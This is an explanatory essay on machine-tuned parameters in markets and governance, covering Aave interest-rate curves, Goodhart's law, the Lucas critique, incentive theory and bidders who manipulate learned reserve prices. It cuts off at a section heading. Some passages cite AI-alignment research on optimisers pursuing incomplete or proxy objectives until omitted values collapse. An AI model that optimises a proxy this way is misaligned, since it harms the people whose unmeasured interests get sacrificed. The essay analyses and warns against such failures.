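# Machine-Tuned Incentives: The Risks of Letting Learned Systems Set the Parameters of Markets and Governance

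## What it means to let a model set a mechanism's parameters

The rules of markets, public programmes and online platforms contain numbers. An auction has a reserve price, the lowest price at which the auctioneer will sell. A tax code has rates and brackets, and a lending pool has a curve that ties the interest rate to the share of the pool on loan. People have traditionally set these numbers by judgement or negotiation and revised them occasionally, but programs increasingly set them instead. Such a program fits a model to records of people's behaviour, computes the value that does best on some measure, and puts that value into effect, sometimes before anyone has reviewed it.

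Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. It turns what participants do (bidding, working, borrowing) into allocations, prices or payments. A parameter is a number in the rules that can change without anyone rewriting them. The tuner is whatever sets the parameter from data, even if it is just a formula in a spreadsheet. The mechanism's designers have an intended outcome, such as depositors always being able to get their money back, but a tuner can only work with a proxy, a stand-in that a computer can count. Much of the trouble with tuning comes from the gap between the proxy and the intended outcome, or from participants who notice the tuner and adjust to it.

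### A lending pool and its interest curve

Pooled lending on a blockchain is a convenient example because its rules are public and a few numbers determine most of its behavior. Aave, one such lending protocol, is a set of programs on Ethereum and other blockchains. Depositors place a token in a common pool and earn interest. Borrowers draw from the pool after posting collateral, meaning other tokens worth more than the loan, and nobody checks their credit. If the collateral loses so much value that it barely covers the debt, outsiders may repay part of the loan and take a corresponding amount of collateral at a discount. This process, called liquidation, protects depositors from a loss.

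Utilisation is the share of the pool's deposits currently out on loan. Sui's *Interest Rates*, the documentation for similar pools on another blockchain, defines it as total borrowed assets divided by total supplied assets. At 100% the pool is empty, and a depositor who wants to leave has to wait until somebody repays or deposits. Liquidators face the same problem when they need to withdraw collateral from a pool before selling it.

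The interest rate is the protocol's tool against an empty pool. Aave's *Borrow Interest Rate* describes the logic: low rates encourage loans when capital is plentiful, and high rates encourage repayments and new deposits when it is scarce. The formula that Aave publishes has two straight pieces that meet at a chosen utilisation level, the kink:

Up to the kink: rate = base + slope1 × (U ÷ kink)

Above the kink: rate = base + slope1 + slope2 × (U − kink) ÷ (1 − kink)

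U is utilisation. Despite its name, slope2 is the total rise in the rate between the kink and 100% utilisation, so the curve's steepness above the kink also depends on where the kink lies. Sui's pools use the same bent shape but multiply their upper slope by utilisation minus the kink, so a slope of 20% there would give a much flatter curve.

Slope2 can make a large difference to what borrowers pay, as in the market for WETH, a token version of ether, Ethereum's currency. According to Chaos Labs' *Adjust WETH Interest Rate Curve on Aave V3* (2026), a proposal by a firm that recommended risk settings to Aave, WETH on the main Ethereum market had a kink of 92% and a slope1 of 2.35% in early February 2026. At 96% utilisation, the pool is halfway from the kink to 100%, because (96 − 92) ÷ (100 − 92) = 0.5. If the base rate is zero, borrowers pay 2.35% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.35% a year when slope2 is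 20%, and 2.35% + 0.5 × 8% = 6.35% when it is 8%.

| Utilisation | Borrow rate, slope2 = 20% | Borrow rate, slope2 = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.18% | 1.18% |
| 92% (kink) | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| 94% | 7.35% | 4.35% |
| 96% | 12.35% | 6.35% |
| 100% | 22.35% | 10.35% |

In the steeper version, each extra point of utilisation above the kink adds 2.5 points to the rate, roughly a hundred times what it adds below. That pushes borrowers to repay, which helps depositors withdraw, but it also charges borrowers more because of withdrawals other people made. The right slope depends on how strongly both groups respond, which the formula doesn't show. The kink is also a matter of judgement. Aave's *Borrow Interest Rate* suggests around 45% for volatile tokens that serve mainly as collateral, less than half of WETH's kink in 2026.

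### The tuning loop

A tuner works in a loop. It records what participants do under the current parameter value and uses those records to estimate how they would respond to other values. It then searches for the value with the best proxy score under those estimates and sets the parameter to it. Participants respond to the new value, and their behavior becomes the data for the next round.

The people who manage Aave's parameters have run this feedback loop by hand. In January 2026, WETH deposits were growing faster than demand to borrow them, and Chaos Labs' *WETH Interest Rate Adjustment on Aave V3* (2026) recommended cutting the target borrow rate from 2.50% to 2.35%. Three weeks later, liquidations and withdrawals had drained the pool. Chaos Labs then recommended a kink of 94% to relieve borrowers and a slope1 of 2.45% to partly offset that relief. *Reduce wETH Slope1*, a proposal from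 April 2026, predicted that borrowers would feel a further cut first, utilisation would then recover, and depositors would notice last because most of them do not follow small changes in the rate.

Small parameter changes can still move a lot of money. *WETH Interest Rate Adjustment* (TokenLogic, 2026) put WETH borrowing on the main market at about $4.1 billion in August. If borrowing held steady and the pool sat at its kink, a change of 0.15 percentage points in slope1 would shift about $6 million a year between borrowers and the other side of the pool.

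Machine-learning researchers study the last step of the circuit, where the response alters the data, as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that predictions which support decisions can change what they predict. An engineer who overlooks this sees only that the data have drifted, and retrains the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws the result as a cycle in which the deployed model influences its surroundings, the surroundings produce new data, and the new data train the next model.

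Repeated retraining may eventually stop changing the model. D(θ) denotes the data that arise while model θ is in use. Perdomo and colleagues call θ performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on D(θ), so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. They worked out when repeated retraining reaches a stable model and when that model is nearly the best available. Roughly, behaviour must not change too sharply when the model changes. A stable model can still be worse than another model θ′ if θ′ is judged on D(θ′), the data that would arise after switching to it.

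So a tuner's settings are not necessarily good just because its forecasts keep coming true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples in which predictions match outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation in them. Suppose depositors leave a pool with exactly the probability that a published risk score assigns. A score of 50% every day would prove accurate over time, but so would a score of zero, which would keep every depositor in the pool instead of losing half of them.

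### Four kinds of tuner

The simplest kind of model is a fitted formula. An auction platform can fit a distribution to past bids and compute the reserve price that would earn the most if bids followed that distribution. Goldberg, Haimowitz and Kritz (2023), at Chaos Labs, proposed a method for revising Aave's interest curves from supply and demand data, when most of the settings had barely changed since the protocol began.

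A feedback controller needs even less of a model. Like a thermostat, it compares a reading with a target and moves the parameter in the direction that should close the gap. Aave's automated slope2 works in a similar way. The program steepens the curve the longer utilisation stays above the kink, and relaxes it afterwards.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. A delivery platform might use it to set the bonus per job at busy hours, with the number of completed orders as the reward. The method takes many trials, and bad trials on a live market cost somebody money, which is a reason to train in simulation first.

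A language model can also set a mechanism's parameters by reading a description of the situation and writing out a number. In the simulated economy of *TaxAgent* (2025), the model receives household data and overall economic results, proposes tax rates meant to balance productivity against equality, and gets the next round's results after households react. *LLM Economist* (2025) also has a language model set marginal tax rates in simulation, and compares the model with a fitted formula named after the economist Emmanuel Saez.

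Many of the tuners that handle real money are fitted formulas or feedback controllers rather than deep networks. For example, the weights in Medicare's payments to private insurers come from a regression. These simpler tuners carry risks too, because participants can exploit a regression just as they can a neural network, and a controller with three settings can still have the wrong target.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

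The classic case of a relationship that failed once policymakers relied on it comes from monetary policy. By the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England had estimated equations that tied the demand for money to incomes, prices and interest rates, and one of them had judged the equations accurate enough to be useful in guiding policy. In 1971 the authorities overhauled the controls on banks. They dropped the ceilings on lending, and the large clearing banks gave up their agreement on interest rates.

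Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), fitted such equations to data ending in the autumn of 1971 and checked their forecasts for the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation underpredicted growth in nine quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, the narrow measure, only two errors were that large. Hacche acknowledged that the equations may have been flawed from the start but thought the reform was the more likely cause. Banks had begun to compete for large deposits, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold, and the data used to fit the equations included no such competition.

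Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, discussed this "troublesome and at times unhappy" experience in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia credits the paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later and suggests people faking a figure. In Hacche's account, no one faked anything, and the equation stopped working after the rules changed and the banks did what had become profitable.

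One national episode is weak evidence for a law. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, provides some further evidence. It reports a 1985 comparison across developed economies, which found that in each country the measure of money targeted by policy behaved differently from the measures that were not targeted. That fits Goodhart's remark, though central banks did not choose their targets at random.

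The Lucas critique supplies a reason for such breakdowns. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), looked at models of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock and θ holds the behavioural coefficients that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, they varied x and kept θ fixed. But θ summarises decisions that people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. If λ describes the policy rule, then θ is really θ(λ), and it moves when the rule does. Lucas gave the example of an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. Households plan their spending around long-run income, which a brief surcharge hardly touches, so they go on spending nearly as before out of a smaller disposable income. A model fitted to ordinary years would forecast a larger drop.

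Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well enough a few quarters ahead, because their users kept refitting them and the refitting absorbed the drift in θ. He objected that this success gave no evidence about policies nobody had tried. Likewise, if a tuner retrains every night, low forecast error on yesterday's market does not show that it can predict the effect of a slope2 value it has never used. How far θ moves is an empirical question, and it may hardly move where participants pay little attention.

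His remedy was to announce rules and keep to them, because when people understand a rule, economists can hope to estimate how they will respond to it. Doing this with a tuner's rules has the same benefit, but published rules are also easier to exploit.

### How optimisation breaks a proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four variants by what breaks the link between proxy and goal. The examples here apply those variants to mechanism parameters.

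Regressional Goodhart arises from noise alone. The proxy equals the goal plus a random error, M = G + error, so selecting for high M also selects for positive errors. Suppose a tuner tries twenty reserve prices for a week each and keeps the one with the highest revenue. Part of that price's lead came from being tried in a good week. If the true differences between prices and the weekly noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, the price can be expected to lose half its lead over the average revenue in later weeks. Central banks may have had the same problem. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost of what reads as Goodhart's own account, describes how each country tended to target whichever measure of money had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes.

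Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the relationship was observed. The model may have been too simple, as when a tuner fits a straight line to how much people work at tax rates between 20% and 40% and then relies on it at 70%. Or the system itself may behave differently outside that range. A lending pool's records might show that higher rates reliably bring in deposits at 93% or 95% utilisation, but at 100% new depositors risk being unable to withdraw their money, and the same rate may attract no one.

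In causal Goodhart, setting the parameter to raise the proxy breaks the proxy's correlation with the goal. Imagine an auction site whose records show that items with many bids sell for more, because desirable items attract both more bids and higher prices. The site's tuner uses the number of bids as its proxy for revenue and lowers the reserve price to attract more of them. This brings in low bids that could never have won, so the number of bids rises while revenue stays the same or falls. The original correlation was real, and the participants did nothing underhand.

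Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. A lending protocol could create the same problem by tying a reward rate to the volume of borrowing. Users would deposit tokens, borrow the same tokens back and collect the reward, and the protocol would record a boom in lending. Another example is bidders who hold back today because their bids will set tomorrow's reserve price.

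The variants often occur together. They all get worse as the proxy is optimised harder, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant thought the problem especially pressing for artificial intelligence.

### Four ways for tuning to fail

When a model sets a parameter, things can go wrong in ways that Goodhart's law does not cover. Four kinds of failure need different remedies, but people debating an incident in public tend to treat them as one problem.

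Proxy divergence means the measure improves while the intended outcome stagnates or gets worse, without anyone trying to deceive the tuner. It includes the regressional, extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law. Better measurement helps, and so does keeping the parameter within the range covered by the data.

Manipulation by participants is the adversarial variant, in which people change their behaviour to influence the parameters they will face later. Collecting more of the same data will not fix it, because the manipulators are producing that data. The designer has to reduce the gain from manipulation, for instance by using other people's bids to set each bidder's reserve price.

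Sometimes the tuner does exactly what its operator wants and harms other people. If a platform tunes drivers' pay to widen its own margin and succeeds, its proxy matches its goal. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning a pattern from steering people towards a different one, and uses the term performative power for how far a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that firms with a lot of this power can move whole populations towards outcomes more profitable for themselves. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose interests the mechanism is supposed to serve. A more accurate tuner would make the harm worse, so the remedies are competition, regulation or a change in who controls the objective.

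Plain errors in the automation interest theorists least, but they may do as much damage as other kinds of failure. A program might read a stale price, mix up two units or ignore a limit in its specification. This can happen even when the proxy is sound and the participants are honest. Outsiders can struggle to identify these errors because a bug and an unannounced design decision can look the same in the data. When LlamaRisk, another firm that assesses risk for Aave, found that the automated slope2 had fallen below its specified floor, it had to ask Chaos Labs for the deployed settings and an explanation.

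## Theory: when a tuner raises the measure and lowers the outcome

Economists studied proxy divergence as a problem of pay long before programs set prices. An employer sets the size of a bonus and workers respond to it, much as depositors and borrowers respond to the slope of an interest curve. Simple models of pay show how large the bonus should be when the measure is imperfect, and what happens when someone sets it by looking at the measure alone.

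### Paying for part of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage, when the theory of the time implied that employers should tie pay to results whenever they can measure them. They argued that most jobs consist of several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention towards whatever earns the bonus. In the American dispute over paying teachers by test scores, supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam.

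In the sharpest version of the argument, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects those completely. Without a bonus, the contractor will willingly work up to a certain number of hours and split them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor stops spending time on care. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

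That result needs effort to be perfectly interchangeable between the tasks, which is why even a tiny bonus is decisive. In the more general model, the best bonus shrinks gradually. With a noise-free measure it comes to

bonus = B1 − d × B2

where B1 is the value of one more unit of measured effort, B2 is the value of a unit of unmeasured effort, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra measured unit displaces. If B1 is 1, B2 is 1.5 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.25. If the unmeasured work is worth more than 2, the best bonus is negative. And if the tasks help each other, so that d is negative, the employer should pay more than the measured work is worth.

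Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned outlets typically got no explicit bonus based on sales or profit. Their theory attributes this difference to who owns the outlet's long-term value, which is hard to measure. The comparison fits the theory, but it can't rule out other differences between franchised outlets and the ones a chain keeps.

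In *misaligned agents*, Chaigneau (2026) shows that instead of using weak incentives, a firm can hire managers who already care about what it measures badly and tie their pay strongly to what it measures well. The operator of an open market usually can't choose its participants that way.

### A bonus rate set from the wrong score

George Baker, another economist, studied measures with a different flaw, which is that they respond to effort in the wrong proportions. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his 1992 model as one in which a flawed proxy leads people to misdirect their effort, so the best incentives are weaker than standard theory suggests. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. A version without risk is simple enough to work through by hand.

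A participant chooses two effort levels, a = (a1, a2). The vector f gives how much each effort contributes to true value, and g gives how much each contributes to the measure. The operator pays b for each unit of the measure.

- True value: f·a = f1a1 + f2a2
- Measure: g·a = g1a1 + g2a2
- Pay: b × (g·a)
- Cost of effort: ½|a|² = ½(a1² + a2²)

The participant maximises pay minus cost, which gives a = bg. Effort follows the measure, and b only scales it up or down. Total surplus is true value minus the cost of effort, since pay merely moves money from one side to the other:

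surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

This is highest at b = (f·g)/|g|².

Now let f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2). The second activity is pure gaming, because it creates no value but moves the measure twice as much as useful work does. Then f·g = 1 and |g|² = 5, so the best b is 0.2 and the surplus is 0.1. If the operator could pay for true value directly, the surplus would be 0.5.

Suppose a tuner sets b to maximise measured output net of pay. Measured output is 5b, so the tuner's score is 5b(1 − b), which peaks at b = 0.5.

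| Bonus rate b | Tuner's score | True surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.125 |

As b rises to 0.2, the tuner's score and the true surplus rise together, so a cautious operator who watched the first few steps would see nothing wrong. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the score by more than half but turns a small gain into a loss. At b = 0.5, the operator pays 1.25 for work worth 0.5, a real loss of 0.75, while the dashboard shows a profit of 1.25. Participants gain 0.625, which is less than the operator loses.

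The tuner can predict measured output exactly at every b and still miss the mistake, because it never observes true value. In this model, one audit at any rate would be enough to find the best b, which always equals true value divided by measured output. At b = 0.5, for example, true value is 0.5 and measured output is 2.5, so the best b is 0.2. Real participants won't respond this neatly, but occasionally checking a sample of the work directly can still give an operator information that more data on measured output would not.

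### The best-looking of a hundred settings

Noise alone can also mislead a tuner, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Suppose a tuner tests 100 reserve prices that would all earn the same in the long run, and picks the one with the highest estimated weekly revenue. Each estimate contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $1,000. On average, the highest of the 100 estimates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the true revenue, so the chosen price appears to earn about $2,500 a week more than it will. With 10 prices the overestimate averages about $1,540, and with 10,000 it averages about $3,850.

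*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the apparent gain from picking the best of N candidates as proportional to √(2 ln N) for large N. If the candidates differ in true value, some of that gain is real. The real share equals the square of the correlation between the measure and the goal, and it stays the same as N grows. At a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the apparent gain is noise.

When all the prices are equally good, choosing any one of them does no harm. The harm comes from decisions that rely on the estimate, such as paying $2,000 a week for a tuning service that seems to bring in $2,500. Uneven noise is worse, because settings with few trials have noisier estimates and so get chosen more often than they should. Those settings are likely to be the extreme ones that people had avoided.

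Both problems are easy to remedy. Testing the winning setting again gives an unbiased estimate, because the new noise did not affect which setting was selected. Collecting four times as much data on every setting halves both the noise and the overestimate.

### Mild and severe Goodhart effects

Picking from noisy estimates still helps on average if the settings really differ and the noise is normal, but other kinds of error do more harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. They represent harder optimisation by looking only at cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m.

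They distinguish four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the measure gradually loses its correlation with the goal among the top scorers, but the goal still rises. In the weak case, the goal levels off below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

The effect of pushing up the measure depends largely on how common extreme errors are. It is benign if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. For instance, if they are independent and have variances of 4 and 1, each extra point on the measure comes with 0.8 points of the goal on average. But if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning it is occasionally enormous, and the goal is not, a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error, and selecting for even higher scores mostly selects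 for bigger errors. When the error is independent of the goal, this is the weak case.

In the paper's strong case, the error is heavy-tailed and tied to the goal, with the largest errors where the goal is lowest. For one choice of parameters, doubling an already high bar cuts the expected goal to a quarter of its previous value. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

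When the error is negatively correlated with the goal, raising the measure can lower the goal even without heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for normal variables assumes that the goal varies more than the error. If the error instead has four times the goal's variance and a correlation of −0.75 with the goal, their formula gives a loss of 0.25 in the goal for every extra point on the measure.

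An operator cannot easily tell in advance which case applies, because they see only M, and records of ordinary weeks contain little information about extreme errors. The analysis also leaves out hostile participants, as Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge.

### Leaving something off the list

A measure can be accurate about everything it covers and still cause harm through what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting that attribute could have been used to raise the score.

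Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and can't go below zero. As the system shifts resources from the last two to the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls. At 7, 7, 1 and 1 the total is back to 16, but the objective, which is the sum of the first two scores, has risen from 2 to 14. Reducing the last two scores, diversity and well-being, to zero raises the objective by only another 0.14 and lowers the total to about 14.1. Early gains are therefore weak evidence that a tuner is safe to leave running.

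Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further and says that optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. It needs several assumptions:

- More of every attribute is better, and more of every attribute uses up some of the shared resource.
- Pushing any attribute far enough in exchange for others eventually becomes impossible or not worth it. Diminishing returns can ensure this.
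- At least one omitted attribute can fall very far before it reaches its floor.
- The machine pursues the same objective all the way to its limit.

The third assumption often fails in a real mechanism. A depositor in a lending pool can lose no more than the deposit, and participants who can leave will do so before things get that bad. "Arbitrarily worse off" is therefore too strong a forecast for a tuner that controls one interest rate. But the outcome can still rise and then fall under much weaker assumptions, as it does in the recommendation example, where no score can go below zero.

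*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by considering how much information an objective needs to contain. The paper studies an agent that knows its environment well and can choose from a vast range of strategies. Under the paper's conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In the same setting, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results. A program that moves one slope within a set range is much closer to the limited agent, so the worry applies more strongly to a language model that can rewrite the rules of a market.

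### The right objective in the wrong place

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that putting an operator's real priorities into the tuner's training objective as fully as possible can produce a worse model, even when those priorities are exactly right.

Their leading case is a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a real case is much worse than raising a false alarm. Engineers often build this into the loss, the score that training reduces, for example by making pneumonia images count 99 times as much as the others. The alternative is to train with equal weights, so that the model learns plain probabilities, and to apply the 99-to-1 trade-off to its predictions afterwards. With two classes, a learned probability q becomes

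adjusted prediction = 99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

Autor and colleagues compared the two methods using a deep neural network on chest X-rays and a transformer on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. Each test gave one class 99 times the weight of any other, and the researchers trained each version five times. They then scored both versions on new images by the weighted loss, which only the first version had been trained to minimize. They also scored how well the final classifications served the decision-maker's priorities.

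| Emphasised class | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in decision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

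Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower average loss every time. In every case except infiltration, the worst run with this method beat the best run with the other. Another X-ray test, which weighted each condition by its rarity instead, showed a 3.73% reduction. Decisions improved less, and sometimes not at all, because a better probability often leads to the same classification.

Autor and colleagues explain this by saying that, during training, a model learns both how likely pneumonia is and what to report given that likelihood. The weights are right for reporting but can make the model worse at learning the likelihood. Under the formula above, a probability of 10% becomes a prediction of about 92%, 50% becomes 99%, and 90% becomes 99.9%. Telling a 50% case from a 90% case barely changes the output, so training does little to teach the model the difference. At very low probabilities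 the effect can reverse, and weighted training might do better where the task is easy.

Without the adjustment, the model trained with equal weights did significantly worse than weighted training on the weighted loss. It should have won even then if the simpler explanation were right and weights just made estimates noisier. This makes the incentive account more plausible, although the experiments measured only the results, not the incentive to learn. The figures also take each run at its best point on the test images, which overstates how well both methods perform.

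Managers of a lending pool who fear an empty pool far more than idle deposits face a similar choice. They could first fit an even-handed forecast of utilisation, then account for that fear when they choose slope2. The X-ray result favours this order, but it may not fully carry over, because depositors react to the rate, whereas a classifier does not change the lungs it examines.

### When a proxy survives strong optimisation

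In the bonus example, the loss arose because gaming moved the measure so easily. Let g = (1, k), where k is the effect of gaming on the measure relative to that of useful work. The tuner's score still peaks at b = 0.5 for any k, but the best rate is now 1/(1 + k²). At k = 1 the two rates are equal, but only by coincidence, because the score's penalty on bonus payments offsets its failure to account for gaming. When k is below 1, the tuner sets the rate too low. The surplus turns negative only when k is above about 1.73. A tuner can therefore fully optimise a moderately distorted measure and still leave the parties collectively better off than they would be with no bonus.

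A ceiling on b helps when k is unknown. The surplus stays positive as long as b is less than twice its best value, so an operator who is confident that the best value is at least 0.15 can let the tuner choose any b below 0.3. The operator gives up some surplus if the measure turns out to be good.

Limiting the reward itself gives a different kind of guarantee. In *Grounded Scaling* (2026), the reward lies between −C and C, and the distribution of outcomes that a checking system reports differs from the true distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε. The true average reward can then fall short of the reported one by at most C√(2ε). With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.2. The guarantee requires the divergence to stay that small for the outcomes the optimised setting produces, which an audit of last year's records under last year's setting doesn't establish.

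How the tuner searches also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses two ways of improving a language model against an imperfect reward. One draws multiple answers from the original model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The other retrains the model with a penalty for moving away from the original. Under stated limits on how heavy the reward's tail is, the first method avoids the severe collapse that the second can suffer. For a mechanism, the nearest equivalent of the first method is choosing among a modest number of settings that people have already used safely.

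Small steps can also keep an incomplete objective useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the objective covers the attributes that matter most at the moment, a higher score means higher utility within some region around the current state. The person can let the machine work inside that region, stop it, choose a new objective and start again. This result assumes that the machine never damages an omitted attribute without some gain in return. Without this assumption, the only guarantee against loss is to switch the machine off at once. The person must also know which attributes currently matter most, and those may be the hardest to measure. In a lending pool, the person would check before each new round of tuning whether depositors can still withdraw, even if the tuner's score contains only interest income.

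The participant in the bonus model takes b as given and responds to it. A participant who knows that the tuner will use today's behaviour to set tomorrow's b has another reason to change the data the tuner receives.

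## Theory: participants who shape the data the tuner learns from

Auctions are the best place to study this, because economists know how people should bid when nobody will use their bids against them later. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. When the seller has fixed the reserve in advance, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

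Suppose an advertising slot is worth $10 to a company. Its bid determines whether it wins, but the reserve and the other bids determine what it pays. If it bids $12 instead of $10, the only extra slots it wins are priced between $10 and $12, and it loses money on them. If it bids $8, it misses profitable slots priced between $8 and $10.

That argument covers one auction at a time. If the seller uses today's bids to compute tomorrow's reserve, a low bid today also lowers the price tomorrow. Bidders can then gain over the series by bidding below their true value, even though each auction is truthful on its own.

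### One buyer and a learned reserve

Suppose a seller offers one buyer a new item each round. The buyer's value for each item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With no rivals, the buyer gets the item whenever it bids at least the reserve price r, and it pays r. The seller therefore looks for the r that maximises r times the share of bids at or above r.

If the buyer bids truthfully, the seller maximises r(1 − r) by setting the reserve r at 1/2. The buyer then buys in half of the rounds, so the seller earns 0.25 a round on average. The items bought are worth 0.75 on average and cost 0.5 each, so the buyer gains 0.125 a round on average.

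Now suppose the buyer always bids half its value. Its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so the seller maximises r(1 − 2r) and sets a reserve of 1/4. The buyer's bid reaches 1/4 when its value is at least 1/2, so it buys in the same rounds as before, at half the price. The buyer now gets 0.25 a round and the seller 0.125.

This depends on a seller who takes bids at face value and a buyer who is willing to wait. While the reserve is still 1/2, a buyer who halves its bids wins nothing and gives up 0.125 a round. Once the reserve drops, the buyer earns 0.125 a round more than it would by bidding truthfully. If the seller updates the reserve after each batch of rounds, halving bids is profitable only for a buyer who values each batch more than half as much as the one before it.

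Someone who buys one lamp on eBay has no reason to try to shape the data the seller learns from. *Learning in repeated auctions*, a survey by Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), contrasts such shoppers with the firms that buy display advertising on behalf of many advertisers. A few of these firms face the same seller billions of times a day, so they can plan ahead. If they also know the pricing rule the seller has committed to, they have the same advantage over the seller that the seller has over one-off shoppers.

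### Bidding high to bring the reserve down

Halving bids takes money from the seller, but a cleverer strategy gives the buyer the same gain and costs the seller nothing. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Thresholding at the monopoly price*, worked it out, several of them at the research lab of Criteo, an advertising company. The monopoly price is the reserve that would earn the most from truthful bids, here 1/2. The buyer bids truthfully above it and too much below it:

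bid = 0.25 ÷ (1 − value), for values below 1/2

A worthless item gets a bid of 0.25, and an item worth 0.3 gets about 0.36. For any reserve r between 0.25 and 0.5, the share of bids at or above r is now 0.25 ÷ r, so the seller's expected revenue is r × 0.25 ÷ r = 0.25 at every reserve in that range. Raising the lowest bids very slightly makes the lowest of these reserves earn the most, and the reserve falls to about 0.25.

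| Buyer's strategy | Learned reserve | Rounds with a sale | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Half of value | 0.25 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Thresholding | 0.25 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The buyer now pays 0.25 every round, even for items worth less than that. It accepts small losses on those items because buying them lowers the price of everything else. The extra gain comes from items that went unsold under the higher reserve.

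Nedelec and colleagues calculated that, against one rival who bids truthfully, thresholding raises the strategic bidder's average gain from 0.083 to 0.132, an increase of 57%. The seller and the rival each get the same as before. A strategic bidder who knows the distribution of its rival's bids can reach about 0.147. When values follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for advertisers, the basic strategy raises the bidder's average gain by 29.5%.

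A bidder can manipulate a tuner without making the mechanism worse overall. The reserve price had kept some items from people who wanted them, and thresholding partly undoes that. But it works against a seller who uses the tuner to raise revenue. If all the bidders have the same value distribution and use the best thresholding strategy, they do as well in equilibrium as they would with no reserve price.

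### Shading against an unknown algorithm

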